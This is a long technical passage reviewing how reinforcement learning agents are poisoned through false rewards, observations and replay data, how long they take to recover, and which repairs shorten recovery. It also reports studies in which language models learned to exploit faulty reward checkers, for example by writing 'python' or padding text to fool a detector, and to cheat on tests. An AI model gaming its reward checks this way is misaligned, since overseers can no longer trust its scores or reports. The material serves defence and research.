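Deep agents can hold false information in their replay memory as well as in their learned values. Behzadan and Munir's 2018 survey describes attackers who insert invented steps into this memory or alter real ones, possibly between training sessions when the agent isn't running. An attacker can also corrupt the memory without access to it, because a learning agent stores false rewards and observations just as it stores true ones. It also stores steps in which the machine performed a different action from the one recorded. The agent may then train on the same false step many times.

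A typical replay memory discards its oldest step whenever it adds a new one. If it holds $M$ steps and the attack lasted long enough to fill it, the share of false steps after $k$ true ones is $1 - k/M$. *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) used a memory of 50,000 steps for the pole-balancing task CartPole. In the machine example, a memory of that size would greatly prolong recovery, because the network fits the average of the stored rewards. When half the stored "continue" steps are false, the estimate for "continue" is still 5. It drops below the estimate of 1 for "repair" only when true steps make up 90% of the memory, which takes 45,000 steps, or about five months at five minutes a step. More training per step would not help, because most of the data still support the false value.

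The wait is much shorter if the agent already has a good estimate of the alternative's value. If it correctly valued "repair" at 9, its estimate for "continue" would fall below that after 5,000 steps, once true steps made up a tenth of the memory.

Behzadan and Hsu observed the opposite case, in which false steps replaced true ones in an agent's memory. When they altered 80% or 100% of a trained agent's observations, its score peaked briefly at first, which they attributed to true steps still in the memory. The effect disappeared about 50,000 steps after the attack began, just as the last of the true steps left the memory. They never stopped the attack, so they did not measure how long true data take to replace false data. If the memory simply discards its oldest steps, replacement takes the same time in either direction.

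Many agents do not draw from the memory evenly. Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* that under *prioritised replay*, the agent is more likely to draw steps that its current estimates predict badly. After an attack this could help at first, because the new true steps contradict the false values and the agent draws them often. Once the values start to improve, though, the agent predicts the leftover false steps badly and draws those more often instead. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task.

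Emptying the memory would remove the stored steps, but the network would keep the values it had already learned from them.

### Adapting while the attack continues

In 2017, Behzadan and Munir tested how DQN agents adapted to altered images in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. They trained the agents until their scores were at or near their best, then began making tiny pixel changes to the images the agents observed, designed to make the network choose a wrong action. The chance of altering each image was fixed at 20%, 40%, 80% or 100%. The rewards were not altered, and the agents kept learning.

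At 20% and 40%, the average score fell fairly steadily and then climbed back. At 80% and 100%, it did not recover before the runs ended, though it might have in longer runs.

Behzadan and Munir suggest that the replay memory explains the turning point. It is full of true images when the attack starts, so altered images have to reach a "critical mass" before random batches contain enough of them for the agent to adapt. This may well explain the delay at 20% and 40%, but it does not explain the failures at higher rates, since altered images reach any critical mass sooner at 80% than at 20%. The agents that failed presumably had too few true images left to learn from.

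The researchers then tested the resulting policies on true images. Agents that had recovered during the attack played almost as well as the originals, but those trained at 80% and 100% played far worse, so in these agents the damage outlasted the false images. The researchers did not measure recovery time, because they kept the policies fixed during the test instead of letting the agents continue learning from true images.

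Every run used either $\epsilon$-greedy exploration or NoisyNet, which adds random noise to the network's weights and adjusts the amount during training. At 20% and 40%, the $\epsilon$-greedy agents' performance fell less, while the NoisyNet agents began to recover in fewer iterations. Behzadan and Munir interpret this as showing that $\epsilon$-greedy is more robust and NoisyNet possibly more resilient. An operator would care more about the total reward lost, which depends on both the depth and the length of the dip, and the comparison doesn't establish which method loses less. Their 2018 survey describes another of their studies, on three Atari games, in which NoisyNet agents withstood attacks during training significantly better. The ranking may therefore depend on the game or the attack.

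The percentages apply only to an attacker who picks images at random. In experiments on Pong described in the survey, Kos and Song also attacked a fully trained agent while it kept learning. Altering one image at regular intervals had little effect. Altering images only when the agent predicted a high reward, and so was probably close to scoring, did far more harm. A careful attacker might therefore prevent recovery while altering well under 40% of the images.

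### Is there a threshold at one half?

Behzadan and Hsu tried to explain in 2019 why agents recovered at 40% but not at 80%. They divided the stored steps that begin with an observation $s$ into true ones and ones in which the attacker had made a different state look like $s$. If a share $p$ of these steps are altered, the average error that drives learning is, in simplified form,

$$p\,\bigl[\tilde r + \gamma V(\tilde s')\bigr] + (1-p)\,\bigl[r + \gamma V(s')\bigr] - V(s)$$

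where $V$ is the estimated value of a state, $r$ and $s'$ are the reward and next state in the true steps, and $\tilde r$ and $\tilde s'$ are those in the altered ones. The altered steps pull the estimate away from its correct value. Behzadan and Hsu argued that this bias shrinks only if the agent becomes more and more likely to draw true steps as training goes on. For an attacker who wants any wrong action, and an agent that draws all stored steps with equal probability, they reduced the condition to a simple rule: the attacker must alter fewer than half the observations.

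Their CartPole experiment agreed with the rule. The agent recovered quickly at 20% and 40% but not at 80% or 100% within the observed training. This is weak support because they tested nothing between 40% and 80%, so any threshold in that range would fit equally well. The Atari experiments used the same four percentages, so they cannot narrow the range.

The analysis also assumes uniform sampling, but the paper's listed settings include prioritised replay. If altered steps produce larger prediction errors than true ones, the agent will sample them more often than their share of the memory implies. A 40% attack could then supply more than half of the training data, in which case the recovery at 40% would be evidence against the rule.

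The reasoning also has a gap. The original condition implies that the bias shrinks only if the share of true steps in the memory keeps rising. Under a steady 20% attack, that share falls from 100% to 80% and stays there, yet the agents recovered. Requiring the share to exceed one half is a different condition, and the paper does not derive one from the other.

The usual training rule moves an estimate towards the average of its targets, so false data need not be a majority to change which action the agent prefers. In the machine example, if a share $p$ of the rewards for "continue" are a false 1 and the rest a true 0, "continue" looks worth $10p$. It looks worth more than a correctly valued "repair" only when $p$ is above 0.9. If the false reward is 3, the threshold drops to 0.3. How much false data an agent can tolerate depends on how large the errors are and how far apart its actions are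 in value. A given agent probably cannot adapt above some level of attack, but neither the analysis nor the experiments show that this level is one half.

### Delayed learning and wrong lessons

Some corruption only slows learning. When the corruption stops, the agent has learned less than it otherwise would have, but it has no false preference to unlearn. Other corruption teaches the agent to prefer the wrong actions, and this is the kind that leaves the long-lasting values described above.

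In 2018, Han and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on an agent as it learned to defend a simulated network of 32 nodes. The agent could isolate infected nodes, and had to keep a critical server safe and connected to as many other nodes as possible. In the first attack, they flipped the sign of the reward in up to 5% of the agent's experiences, choosing the flips that most increased its training error. The agent still learned its best response, which saved 21 nodes, although learning could take significantly longer. Behzadan and Munir repeat this conclusion in their survey. The second attack falsified the agent's observations, reporting one infected node as clean and one clean node as infected at every step. Agents trained under this attack saved only 3.3 nodes on average.

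This comparison of false rewards with false observations was uneven, because the reward attack altered 5% of the experiences while the observation attack could alter all of them. False rewards can change what an agent learns, as the black-box attacks of Xu, Zeng and Singh did on many tasks by consistently penalising chosen actions. Han and colleagues instead flipped rewards to increase the training error, which did not require favouring the same wrong action each time.

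Studies from 2026 examine the same distinction in the training of language models. The model writes answers to problems in mathematics or programming, and an automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Real checkers make mistakes, for example when a set of software tests misses a bug. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed mistakes that occur at random, and found that the outcome depends on one number:

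$$J = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{right answer}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong answer})$$

A checker that rewards 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has $J = 0.5$, the difference between the two rates. In the paper's model of training, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero when $J$ is positive, stays the same when $J$ is zero, and grows when $J$ is negative. Experiments with a small model learning to write Python code showed the same change at $J = 0$.

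When $J$ is above zero, the noise only delays learning, but the delay can be very long. With a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the training time. If the checker sometimes rejects right answers, the share falls only as $1/t$. Late in training, cutting the remaining errors to a tenth means extending the run to about three times its length in the first case and ten times in the second. A developer with a fixed budget will stop before then and end up with a worse model. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), cites one such result from Rad and colleagues. The model trained at $J = 0.3$ scored 14.6 or 16.0, depending on which kind of checker mistake was more common, while the model trained with a perfect checker scored 20.8.

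Moderate random noise can do very little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also measured the effect of reversing random groups of scores, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained on simple programming problems. The final score stayed within 1 percentage point of noise-free training up to 20% noise and within about 2 points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, and the true loss at 20% noise could be nearly 3 points. From 40% noise, the score dropped substantially. Tolerance varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a Qwen model lost under 4 points when 40% of the questions had reversed rewards, while a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so researchers may be underestimating the harm.

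In the experiments with reversed groups, the noise was also redrawn every time a problem came up, so the mistakes could average out, whereas a wrong answer key gives the same wrong reward every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some earlier studies reporting successful learning from entirely wrong answers had used data that contained correct ones. After they re-checked the data, a model trained on truly incorrect answers did 8–10% worse on mathematics than one trained on clean data. Human labelling errors in a database-query task reduced performance by 5–12%. Gupta and Joshi argue that these findings do not contradict the more optimistic results, because the two groups of studies tested different kinds of error.

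The checker's most harmful mistakes are those that a model can learn to trigger. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models on long sums and gave the checker one fault at a time. Faults that rejected right answers mostly caused delay, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. One model switched to Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repeated words. Faults that accepted wrong answers did lasting harm. When the checker rewarded any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models stopped improving early. When the word was "python", they learned to write code-like text with a made-up result, and their true score fell almost to zero. For one of the models, Gupta and Joshi give final scores of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

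The checker's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. A fault that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer had a lower initial error rate than one that accepted them on both sides, but did more damage, apparently because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low. Egashira and colleagues chose a simple task and planted the faults themselves, so their results show what can happen but give little evidence of how often real checkers cause it.

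They also tested whether occasional correct rewards could undo the harm, which is as close as these studies come to testing recovery after an attack. Using a perfect checker on one step in ten got the models past most of the early plateaus. It only slightly slowed the "python" collapse, which took a perfect checker on every second step to prevent. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty checker was still used on the other steps, so the habit kept earning reward. Nobody in these experiments switched the faulty checker off permanently and measured how long the habit lasted.

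Stored data can also pass a false lesson from one model to another. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first trained on records of another model's work, 1.2% of which contained cheating on the tests. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of their own reinforcement learning, and their true scores collapsed. Two of eight models that had not seen any such records also learned to cheat, so the records were not the only cause. The true scores of those two levelled off instead of collapsing.

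## What limits the speed of relearning

After an attack, an agent that is still learning may be unable to replace its bad policy, even once the false data are gone. It needs true experience of better actions and a network that can still learn from that experience, and it may lack one or both.

### Actions the agent has stopped trying

An agent that overvalues an action keeps taking it, so each true reward corrects the error a little. If the agent undervalues an action instead, it avoids that action and gets no data to correct the error.

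Rakhsha and colleagues' penalty attack leaves errors of this kind. In the machine example, the attacker penalises "run gently" and "repair", so the agent runs the machine hard and leaves it damaged. Suppose that when the attack ends, the agent values "continue" at 0 and "repair" at −0.1. It chooses "continue", receives a true reward of 0 and has no error to correct. Without exploration, it will never repair the machine, even once its replay memory contains only these true rewards.

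With $\epsilon$-greedy exploration at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent randomly tries "repair" on one step in twenty. At a learning rate of 0.1, a single try raises the value of "repair" just above zero, and the agent then repairs the machine whenever it isn't exploring. But it still undervalues "run gently", so it alternates between running hard and repairing. That cycle is worth 7.9, against 10 for running gently. If the agent has learned the cycle's value but still estimates the value of "run gently" at 1.4, it must try "run gently" 33 more times before it prefers that action. At one random try in every twenty visits to Normal, this takes about 1,300 steps, or four and a half days at five minutes a step. With ten actions instead of two, it would take roughly five times as long.

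Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, observed the same asymmetry in a simulated maze with a shortcut across lava. At first, an agent that touched the lava lost a point and the episode ended. Balloch then made the lava safe without signalling the change to the agents. Some exploration methods found the shortcut and beat their earlier scores, but others never found it, including DreamerV2, an agent with a learned world model. When Balloch instead changed safe lava to harmful lava, a Dreamer agent adapted fully. Its usual route took it into the lava, so it was certain to encounter the change.

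These were ordinary changes to a maze, but if an attacker made a useful action look dangerous, an agent would probably keep avoiding it, much as some agents kept avoiding lava after it had become safe.

### Primacy bias

Even good data may not help if the network has become hard to train. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes how agents tend to overfit their early experience in a way that damages later learning. In the paper's most extreme test, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience, none of it falsified. The researchers updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

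In a second test, an agent performed poorly when it was updated nine times per step instead of the usual once. An untrained copy then learned quickly from that agent's stored experience and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected adequate data but could not learn from it.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) revised the explanation in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, after repeating the first test on a simpler task with 1,000 random steps and 25,000 to 100,000 updates. Agents given more updates started learning later, but they could still learn with enough time and new data. Their value estimates had grown enormously during the repeated updates, even for actions in the data, and the agents had to unlearn those values first. In some runs, the estimates instead collapsed and the network stayed stuck, which might explain the failure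 in 2022.

Hussing and colleagues traced the runaway values to overestimates of actions the agent had never tried, which the training method then amplified. When they scaled the network's internal features to a fixed length, the values stayed realistic, and the agent began to learn immediately after the same 100,000 updates. Overfitting alone would not explain the runaway values, because a network that had overfitted the early data would still have roughly correct values for that data. False rewards can also inflate value estimates, so an attack could plausibly cause a similar delay, but neither study tested this.

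### Loss of plasticity and dormant units

Loss of plasticity is a network's declining ability to learn from new data after long training. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured it with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. One agent played five Atari games in a fixed order, for 20 million frames each, then repeated the cycle. It kept its network and replay memory from game to game. The researchers compared its learning curves with those of a new agent on its first visit to each game.

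In most games, the agent learned more slowly each time it returned, and it usually finished the visit with a worse policy than before. Eventually it stopped improving. Leftover data from the previous game cannot be the main reason, because the replay memory held only one million frames. New frames had replaced that data after the first twentieth of each visit, and the agent still learned badly for the rest of the visit.

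Each time the network returned to *Alien*, one of the games, its weights changed less, even though its errors remained large and should have produced large corrections. Fewer of its units were active, too. A typical unit in such a network outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every observation, the unit contributes nothing, and the training rule no longer changes its incoming weights.

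Researchers call a unit *dormant* if its output is very small compared with the rest of its layer. The usual score, which Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) give in their survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is

$$s_i = \frac{\text{average size of unit } i\text{'s output}}{\text{mean of these averages across the layer}}$$

and a unit is dormant if $s_i$ is at or below a chosen threshold. Suppose four units have average outputs of 2, 1.9, 0.1 and 0. The layer's mean is 1, so with a threshold of 0.1 the last two units are dormant and half the layer does almost no work. Klein and colleagues consider it unclear whether dormant units cause the loss of plasticity or only accompany it. They also think that many updates per step make the loss worse but are unlikely to be its main cause, since it also occurs in agents with few updates.

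More recent work supports the existence of the problem but has not settled its cause, which *AltNet* (2025) describes as unknown. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks with different amounts of noise in their observations and actions. Noise could speed up the loss of plasticity on harder tasks but help the network stay trainable on easier ones. The loss was greatest early in training. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable value estimates did more damage than any gradual loss of plasticity, which fits the diagnosis by Hussing and colleagues.

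What an agent learned earlier may also affect how fast it relearns. *Reset & Distill* (2024) reports that two standard algorithms completely failed to learn a simulated robot task, push-wall, after learning another, sweep-into. Methods for preserving plasticity did not fully solve the problem. If the same is true of poisoned agents, recovery time may depend on which target policy the attacker taught.

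Nearly all of these studies concern ordinary changes in the task or ordinary training, so applying them to attacks is an inference. The argument for it is that an attack changes the agent's data both when it starts and when it ends, often abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that existing research assumes abrupt changes, and reports that gradual changes reduce the loss of plasticity.

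But switching from one Atari game to another changes the images, the rules and the scale of the rewards all at once, and few attacks would do that. When Abbas and colleagues switched only between modes of the same game, they found clear evidence of lost plasticity in one game out of three. In another, *Freeway*, the agent recovered faster each time it returned to a mode and exceeded its earlier scores. They averaged only five runs, because the experiments took more than a month. A single subtle attack may leave plasticity intact. The risk is probably greater for an agent that learns for years and suffers repeated attacks.

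### World models that adapt slowly

An agent with a learned world model should relearn faster, since it can correct one fact in the model and plan again. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, tested whether two such agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, could do this. Each agent controlled a simulated arm from camera images and could move it to either of two targets.

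In the first phase, target 1 gave a reward of 4 and target 2 a reward of 2, so the agents learned to prefer target 1. In the second phase, the researchers cut the reward at target 1 to 1. The arm now started every training episode inside a zone around target 1 that it could not leave, but in tests it could start anywhere. An agent that planned well would combine the new reward with what it already knew about target 2 and switch its preference to target 2.

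Neither agent adapted, whether or not the researchers cleared the replay memory between phases. With the old data still in memory, DreamerV2 kept predicting too high a reward at target 1. With the memory cleared, it predicted that reward correctly, but its predictions for everywhere else became completely wrong. Because it had no data from outside the zone to train on, its network lost what it had learned there, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

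Confinement makes recovery harder in this test than it would be for an agent that can move freely after an attack. But even when the researchers let the agents train everywhere in a third phase, those with the old data in memory still performed poorly. In a follow-up study, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) removed only those old steps that came from situations close to the new ones. PlaNet and DreamerV2 then adapted much better, which supports the explanation that they need to lose the outdated data and keep the rest.

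Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, found that the newer DreamerV3 can also adapt slowly. Yang trained it to make a simulated body walk, then suddenly doubled gravity or halved the motors' strength. One group of agents kept all their old data, another kept only the most recent 10,000 of about 150,000 steps, and a third kept all the data but restarted the part of the model that predicts what happens next. The figures below are average returns over three runs.

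| Change and period | Kept all data | Deleted old data | Restarted prediction model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double gravity, first 30,000 frames | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| Double gravity, next 60,000 frames | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Half motor strength, first 30,000 frames | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| Half motor strength, next 60,000 frames | 173 | 467 | 440 |

After gravity doubled, agents that kept all their data made no progress in 90,000 frames. They might have improved in longer runs, since old steps probably still outnumbered new ones in memory at the end. Deleting old data helped a lot, but the return stayed far below the roughly 900 the agent had earned before the change. Part of that gap may be permanent, because walking is harder under double gravity.

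When Yang raised gravity by only 50%, the agent that kept its old data recovered to about 900 unaided, while the one that deleted it levelled off at about 716. Much of the old data was still useful, so deleting it did more harm than good. All the runs started from the same trained agent on one task, and none involved an attack.

### What theory guarantees for small problems

The theory is more encouraging, at least for tasks small enough to fit in a table. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm whose regret, measured on the true rewards and dynamics, is of order

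$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\Delta},\ \sqrt{T}\right\} + C$$

Here $T$ is the number of episodes, and $\Delta$ is the gap in expected return between the best policy and the second best. The corruption level $C$ is the total amount by which the attacker changes rewards and transitions. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the number of states, actions and steps per episode ($H$). Rewards are scaled so that each episode's total lies between 0 and 1, so a regret of 1 equals the most reward one episode can give.

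To calculate $C$, take the one-step target for each state and action, which is the reward plus the expected value of the next state. The corruption in episode $t$ is the largest error that the attack causes in any such target, multiplied by $H$:

$$c_t = H \max_{s,a,V} \Bigl| \bigl(r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')]\bigr) - \bigl(r_t(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{P_t}[V(s')]\bigr) \Bigr|, \qquad C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

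where $r$ and $P$ are the true rewards and transitions, $r_t$ and $P_t$ the corrupted ones, and $V$ any assignment of values between 0 and 1 to the states. If an attacker adds 0.02 to one reward in a ten-step episode, $c_t$ is 0.2. Doing so in 250 episodes makes $C = 50$.

The first part of the bound is the reward an agent would lose while learning even without an attack. Over 10,000 episodes, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100. If the best policy leads by 0.1, $1/\Delta$ is only 10, and the smaller number applies. The attack adds 50 in either case. Ignoring the omitted factors, the total loss is at most 150, or 0.015 per episode. Over a million episodes, the loss per episode falls to about 0.001 if the attacker does nothing more.

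Adding $C$ rather than multiplying by it makes a large difference. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, had earlier achieved a bound of order $(1+C)\sqrt{T} + C^2$. With the same numbers, this bound is 7,600 out of a possible 10,000, so it guarantees very little. They also pointed out that corrupting the first episodes can do "irrevocable damage" to standard algorithms, which do most of their exploring then.

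Robust algorithms avoid this by continuing to explore. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP*, add an allowance for possible corruption to each action's value. The main part of this allowance stays at its maximum until the agent has tried the action $3C$ times, then shrinks with further tries. False data therefore cannot make the agent abandon a good action early. This algorithm needs to know $C$. Wei and colleagues remove that requirement by running several algorithms together, each designed for a different guess at $C$, and balancing their regret.

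Wu, Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the added regret in tasks with one state, one step per episode and $A$ actions, where the attacker can completely falsify $C$ episodes. Any algorithm, even one that knows $C$, has a regret of at least order $CA$ on some task of this kind, provided there are at least $2CA$ episodes. If the agent tries every action at least $C$ times, it uses about $CA$ episodes, mostly on bad actions. If it tries some action fewer than $C$ times, the attacker could have falsified every result for that action, which might be the best one. For $S$ states, Zhang (2021), in lecture slides on the same paper, gives a regret of at least order $CSA$ when there are at least $2CSA$ episodes.

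A similar limit holds for linear Markov decision processes, the feature-based tasks described earlier, when each state-action pair has $d$ features. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, proved that some task then forces an expected regret of at least

$$\frac{(H-2)(d-1)\,C}{64}$$

even if the agent knows $C$. The result requires $H \ge 3$, $d \ge 2$ and enough episodes, and $C$ here measures relative changes to the transition probabilities. With $H = 10$, $d = 5$ and $C = 50$, the minimum is 25. Their own algorithm matches this dependence on $C$, $H$ and $d$ up to logarithmic factors, but it may have to search through every candidate model of the environment, which is impractical for complicated tasks.

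These results mean that a limited attack need not cause unlimited loss, even if nobody knows when it happened or how large it was. But a regret bound limits only the total loss, so it cannot be used to tell when the agent will have recovered. It is also of little use if the attacker falsifies a reward in every episode, because $C$ then grows as fast as $T$. Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses each episode's corruption before the agent acts. If the attacker sees the action first and the agent does not know $C$, Wu, Yang and colleagues show that an added loss term independent of $T$ must grow at least as fast as $C^2$, which is 2,500 in the example.

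The bounds for finite tasks do not carry over to deep networks because they rely on a separate estimate for every action in every state, and on a count of how often the agent has tried each one. Ten sensors with 100 possible readings each give $10^{20}$ states, so a bound of order $CSA$ is too large to be useful. The theory also does not account for runaway value estimates or dormant units.

The bounds also don't cover irreversible damage. In Lykouris and colleagues' model, every episode starts from a fresh state, so an attack in one episode can make the agent lose at most that episode's reward. On real equipment, damage such as a cracked rotor carries over to the next episode. The extra exploration that protects the agent in theory can also be dangerous there, because the agent may have to try a harmful action many times before it can be sure the bad results were real.

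## Ways to shorten recovery

Operators can restore an older copy of an agent, clean its stored data, reset part of its network or give it knowledge gathered elsewhere, rather than wait for it to relearn from true data. How much time this saves depends mostly on what they know about the attack and what they prepared before it.

These repairs are for agents that learned from false data, including those whose designers froze the policy afterwards. The repairs do not fix a damaged machine, and a backup controller may have to run it in the meantime.

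### Restoring a saved copy

The most direct fix is to load a copy of the agent saved before the attack. In the machine example, an agent restored to correct values would repair the machine on its next step, whereas the poisoned agent left it broken for another 230 steps. The operators can then replay clean data collected since the copy was saved, so that the agent keeps what it learned from that data.

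The operators need to know when the attack began to choose the right copy. A copy saved 20 false rewards into the attack would still leave the machine broken for 97 steps, or about eight hours. A copy that is older than necessary loses only some genuine learning, so an older copy is safer when the date is uncertain, unless the machine has changed a lot since it was saved. The operators also have to restore or clean the replay memory, or the restored network will train on the false steps and learn the same behaviour again.

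*Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Haider, Nadeem and Rahman, 2026) compared several repairs on a simulated power grid. The controllers were neural networks that learned from labelled examples, not reinforcement learning agents, so the results are only a rough guide to the relative effort each repair takes. One network controlled ten electric vehicle charging stations and the other controlled five solar inverters. For 50 rounds of training, starting at round 900 of a planned 3,000, an attacker replaced the correct outputs with harmful ones, such as charging at full power whatever the state of the grid. The researchers then deployed the poisoned networks and tried to repair them.

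The rollback restored the copy from just before the attack and repeated the 50 poisoned rounds with clean data. Partial retraining split the data among four networks in advance and averaged their results, so only the network that the attack had reached needed retraining. Two kinds of unlearning trained a network away from the false outputs and then on clean data. The physics-guided kind also penalised outputs that break physical limits.

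| Repair | Charging load | Time with voltage out of limits | Repair time, charging network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never attacked | 27 kW | 3.5% | – |
| Attacked, no repair | 500 kW | 100% | – |
| Rollback and clean replay | 27 kW | 3.5% | 2 seconds |
| Ordinary unlearning | 115 kW | 100% | – |
| Physics-guided unlearning | 27 kW | 3.5% | 38 seconds |
| Partial retraining | 27 kW | 3.5% | 39 seconds |

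The loads and voltages come from the paper's 24-hour grid simulation. A separate summary in the paper, averaged over repeated runs, gives different voltage figures (61% instead of 100% for the unrepaired networks), but ordinary unlearning still does far worse than the other repairs.

Rollback was fast because the attack was short, and it takes longer when there are more rounds to repeat. Haider and colleagues warn that operators often discover such attacks weeks or months later. By then, routine deletion may have removed the clean copy, or the attacker may have altered it. They recommend physics-guided unlearning for this situation because it needs no old copy, but it does need the poisoned examples. When the logs are incomplete, operators can reconstruct those examples only if they know when the attack happened and what the false outputs looked like.

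Clean replay is harder for a reinforcement learning agent. Haider and colleagues had a source of clean examples for the whole period, but an agent's stored steps cover only the actions it took. If the agent left its machine broken throughout the attack, correcting the rewards afterwards would still leave almost no data about running the machine gently.

### Cleaning the replay memory

Operators who know when the attack began and ended can delete the steps from that period. If they don't know, they could empty the whole memory, but they would lose the true steps too. Nikishin and colleagues found that emptying it at regular intervals badly hurt agents that were not under attack. In Yang's experiments with altered gravity, deleting old data helped after a large change but hurt after a milder one.

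The local filter that Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues designed assumes that newer steps are more trustworthy than older ones from the same part of the environment, so it does not need dates. The agent first moves at random while a small network learns which states are only a few actions apart. The memory then keeps a limited number of steps for each neighbourhood of nearby states. When a neighbourhood is full, a new step replaces only the oldest one there. For agents that train on sequences of camera images, the filter blanks out the old reward but keeps the images, which are still accurate.

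In a version of MountainCar, an agent with this filter adapted to a changed reward while storing about 30,000 steps, whereas an agent with an ordinary memory of 4.5 million steps did not. On a small grid, agents with very large ordinary memories adapted for a while, but their performance fell again once useful old steps from elsewhere on the grid had dropped out of memory.

In the machine example, an agent with an ordinary memory needed about five months to start repairing the machine. The filter could cut this to about three days, because a memory that kept only the latest 1,000 steps from the Damaged state would need 900 true steps.

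During an attack, though, the same rule helps the attacker, because new false steps replace old true ones just as quickly. The filter also keeps false steps for states the agent no longer visits. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested it only on ordinary reward changes in easy-to-explore tasks. If the dynamics changed as well, the agent would have to relearn which states are close together.

### Resetting part of the network

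To help networks that have become hard to train, Nikishin and colleagues give the last few layers, or sometimes the whole network, new random weights while keeping the replay memory. On simulated control tasks, they reset these weights every 200,000 steps. When the original agent had been learning well, its score dropped after each reset but returned to its previous level within a few thousand steps. When it had been learning badly, its score often rose above that level. Resets raised one standard algorithm's typical score across tasks from 501 to 656.

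The agent recovers this quickly because its memory still holds the experience it needs. After an attack, the memory would also hold false steps, and a new network trained on them would quickly learn the false lesson too. The operators therefore have to remove those steps before they reset the network. If they empty the memory and reset the whole network, the agent starts again from nothing.

Some evidence suggests that resets help when observations are unreliable. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that the advantage of resets grew with observation noise, although resets did not improve the final score on one of the three tasks. The noise was random, not chosen by an attacker.

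The drop in performance after a reset is dangerous if the agent is controlling real equipment. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, reduced it by training several agents together and resetting them in turn. Each agent $k$ proposes an action $a_k$, and the system picks one with probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\hat{Q}(s,a_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\hat{Q}(s,a_j)/\tau}}$$

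where $\hat{Q}$ is the value estimate of the agent that has gone longest without a reset, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the choice favours high values. With two proposals valued at 10 and 8 and $\tau = 1$, the system picks the worse one 12% of the time. A newly reset agent tends to propose poor actions, so it rarely gets to act until it has trained for a while. When Kim and colleagues added this to an algorithm with safety limits, it broke those limits less often during training than it did with ordinary resets. *AltNet* reports that performance can still drop significantly, because an untrained network sometimes acts.

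This safeguard could slow recovery from poisoning. The agent that has gone longest without a reset may also have trained on the most false data, and the system uses that agent's estimates to decide which actions to prefer. The system could therefore keep choosing the actions the attacker wants until that agent is reset.

### Removing the influence of selected data

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain data. *TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. It first lowers the agent's value estimates on the trajectories to be forgotten while keeping them high on the others. This can make the agent unstable, so a further phase of training moves its value estimates on the remaining trajectories back towards those of the original agent. Without this phase, returns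 on the Hopper robot were about 1,300 points lower on average.

In a test of the method against poisoning, the recorded actions were altered in 1% or 5% of the trajectories. This cut the average return by 37% on Hopper, 7% on HalfCheetah and 19% on Walker2d. After unlearning, average returns were within 2% of those of agents retrained on clean data. Unlearning used 10,000 training steps, compared with a million for the original training, and took about 1.5% as long as retraining.

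This test was favourable because the attack crudely set actions to 1.5 times their mean, and because Gong and colleagues knew exactly which trajectories were false. Lowering the values also suits attacks that make bad actions look good. If an attacker had instead made "repair" look bad, lowering its value further could make the agent less likely to repair the machine, unless the remaining data contained enough genuine repairs to offset this.

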